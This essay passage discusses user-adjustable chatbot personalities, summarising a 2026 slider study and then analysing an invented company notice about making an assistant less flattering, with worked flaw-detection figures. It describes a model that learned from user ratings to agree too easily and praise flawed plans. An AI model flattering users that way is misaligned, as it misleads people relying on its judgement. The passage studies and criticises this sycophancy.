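Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality as they used it. Participants discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich and a difficult team project. Eight five-position sliders controlled traits such as engagement, vibrancy, "serviceability" (roughly, helpfulness) and subservience. Participants set all eight before each conversation and could move one after each exchange. The software turned the positions into instructions for GPT-4.1.

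People wanted different personalities for different tasks, though helpfulness mattered in all three conversations. In the nightmare conversation, 63 percent moved the sliders back and forth in response to what the chatbot wrote. In the conversation about leading a team, 48 percent, the largest group, mostly left them unchanged. A single preset may suit a user in one conversation and irritate them in the next.

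Participants' average trust was 3.57 out of 5 before the study and 3.85 after it. The sliders may not have caused the increase, because the first score measured trust in AI in general, the second measured trust in this chatbot, and nobody used the same chatbot without sliders. People might have trusted any pleasant chatbot about as much after an hour. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues also did not test what happens when a company changes a personality that users have set up themselves.

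Settings also create a risk, because people can use them to ask for flattery. Two participants liked a "more rough and honest" style, but a slider that lets users reduce subservience also lets them increase it. Even a setting meant only for style can affect substance. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has the same capabilities in every style, but mentions of goblins spread from the Nerdy style to all the others.

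Companies can reduce this risk by separating tone from candour. Users could choose how warm, long or playful an answer is, but no setting would let the model overlook a serious mistake. Companies would have to test this for every setting.

### A notice for a less flattering model

Suppose the company behind Colin's chatbot had sent its users this message two weeks before the update. The company and figures are invented.

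> On 3 March we will make the assistant less flattering. It will praise a plan only when it can say what is good about it, and it will point out serious problems even if you sound excited. We tested it on 1,000 plans, half of them with a serious flaw. The current version pointed out 50 percent of the flaws, and the new one 80 percent. We chose this change because we had trained the current version partly on your ratings and it learned to agree with people too easily, which was our mistake. The new answers are about as long as the old ones and cost us about the same to produce. You may enjoy the new version less, and it will sometimes be wrong. It objected to 10 percent of the sound plans in our test, up from 5 percent. If the assistant recently told you that an important plan was excellent, we suggest asking again after the update. You can choose a Warm, Neutral or Playful tone in Settings.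 In our tests, all three pointed out flaws about equally often. Paying and free users can both use the old version until 3 June to compare answers, and each answer will show which version wrote it.

The first paragraph describes a change that users can test, and in the second the company admits that it chose the change. The statement about costs addresses the most likely suspicion, but it will persuade people only if outsiders can check it. Someone who already distrusts the company may take the admission about ratings as proof that the company used to flatter people for profit.

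The figures also show that users like Colin gain from the change, mainly because they can trust the chatbot more when it doesn't criticise a plan. If half of all plans have a serious flaw, a plan that the old version didn't criticise had a 34 percent chance of having one (0.5 ÷ 1.45). With the new version, the chance is 18 percent (0.2 ÷ 1.1). Objections become slightly less reliable, because 89 percent of the plans the new version criticises are flawed, compared with 91 percent before.

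A company would be most tempted to include the sentence about the three tones without checking that it is true. If the model pointed out only 60 percent of the flaws on the Warm setting, the company would have to fix the setting or tell users that it gives worse advice.
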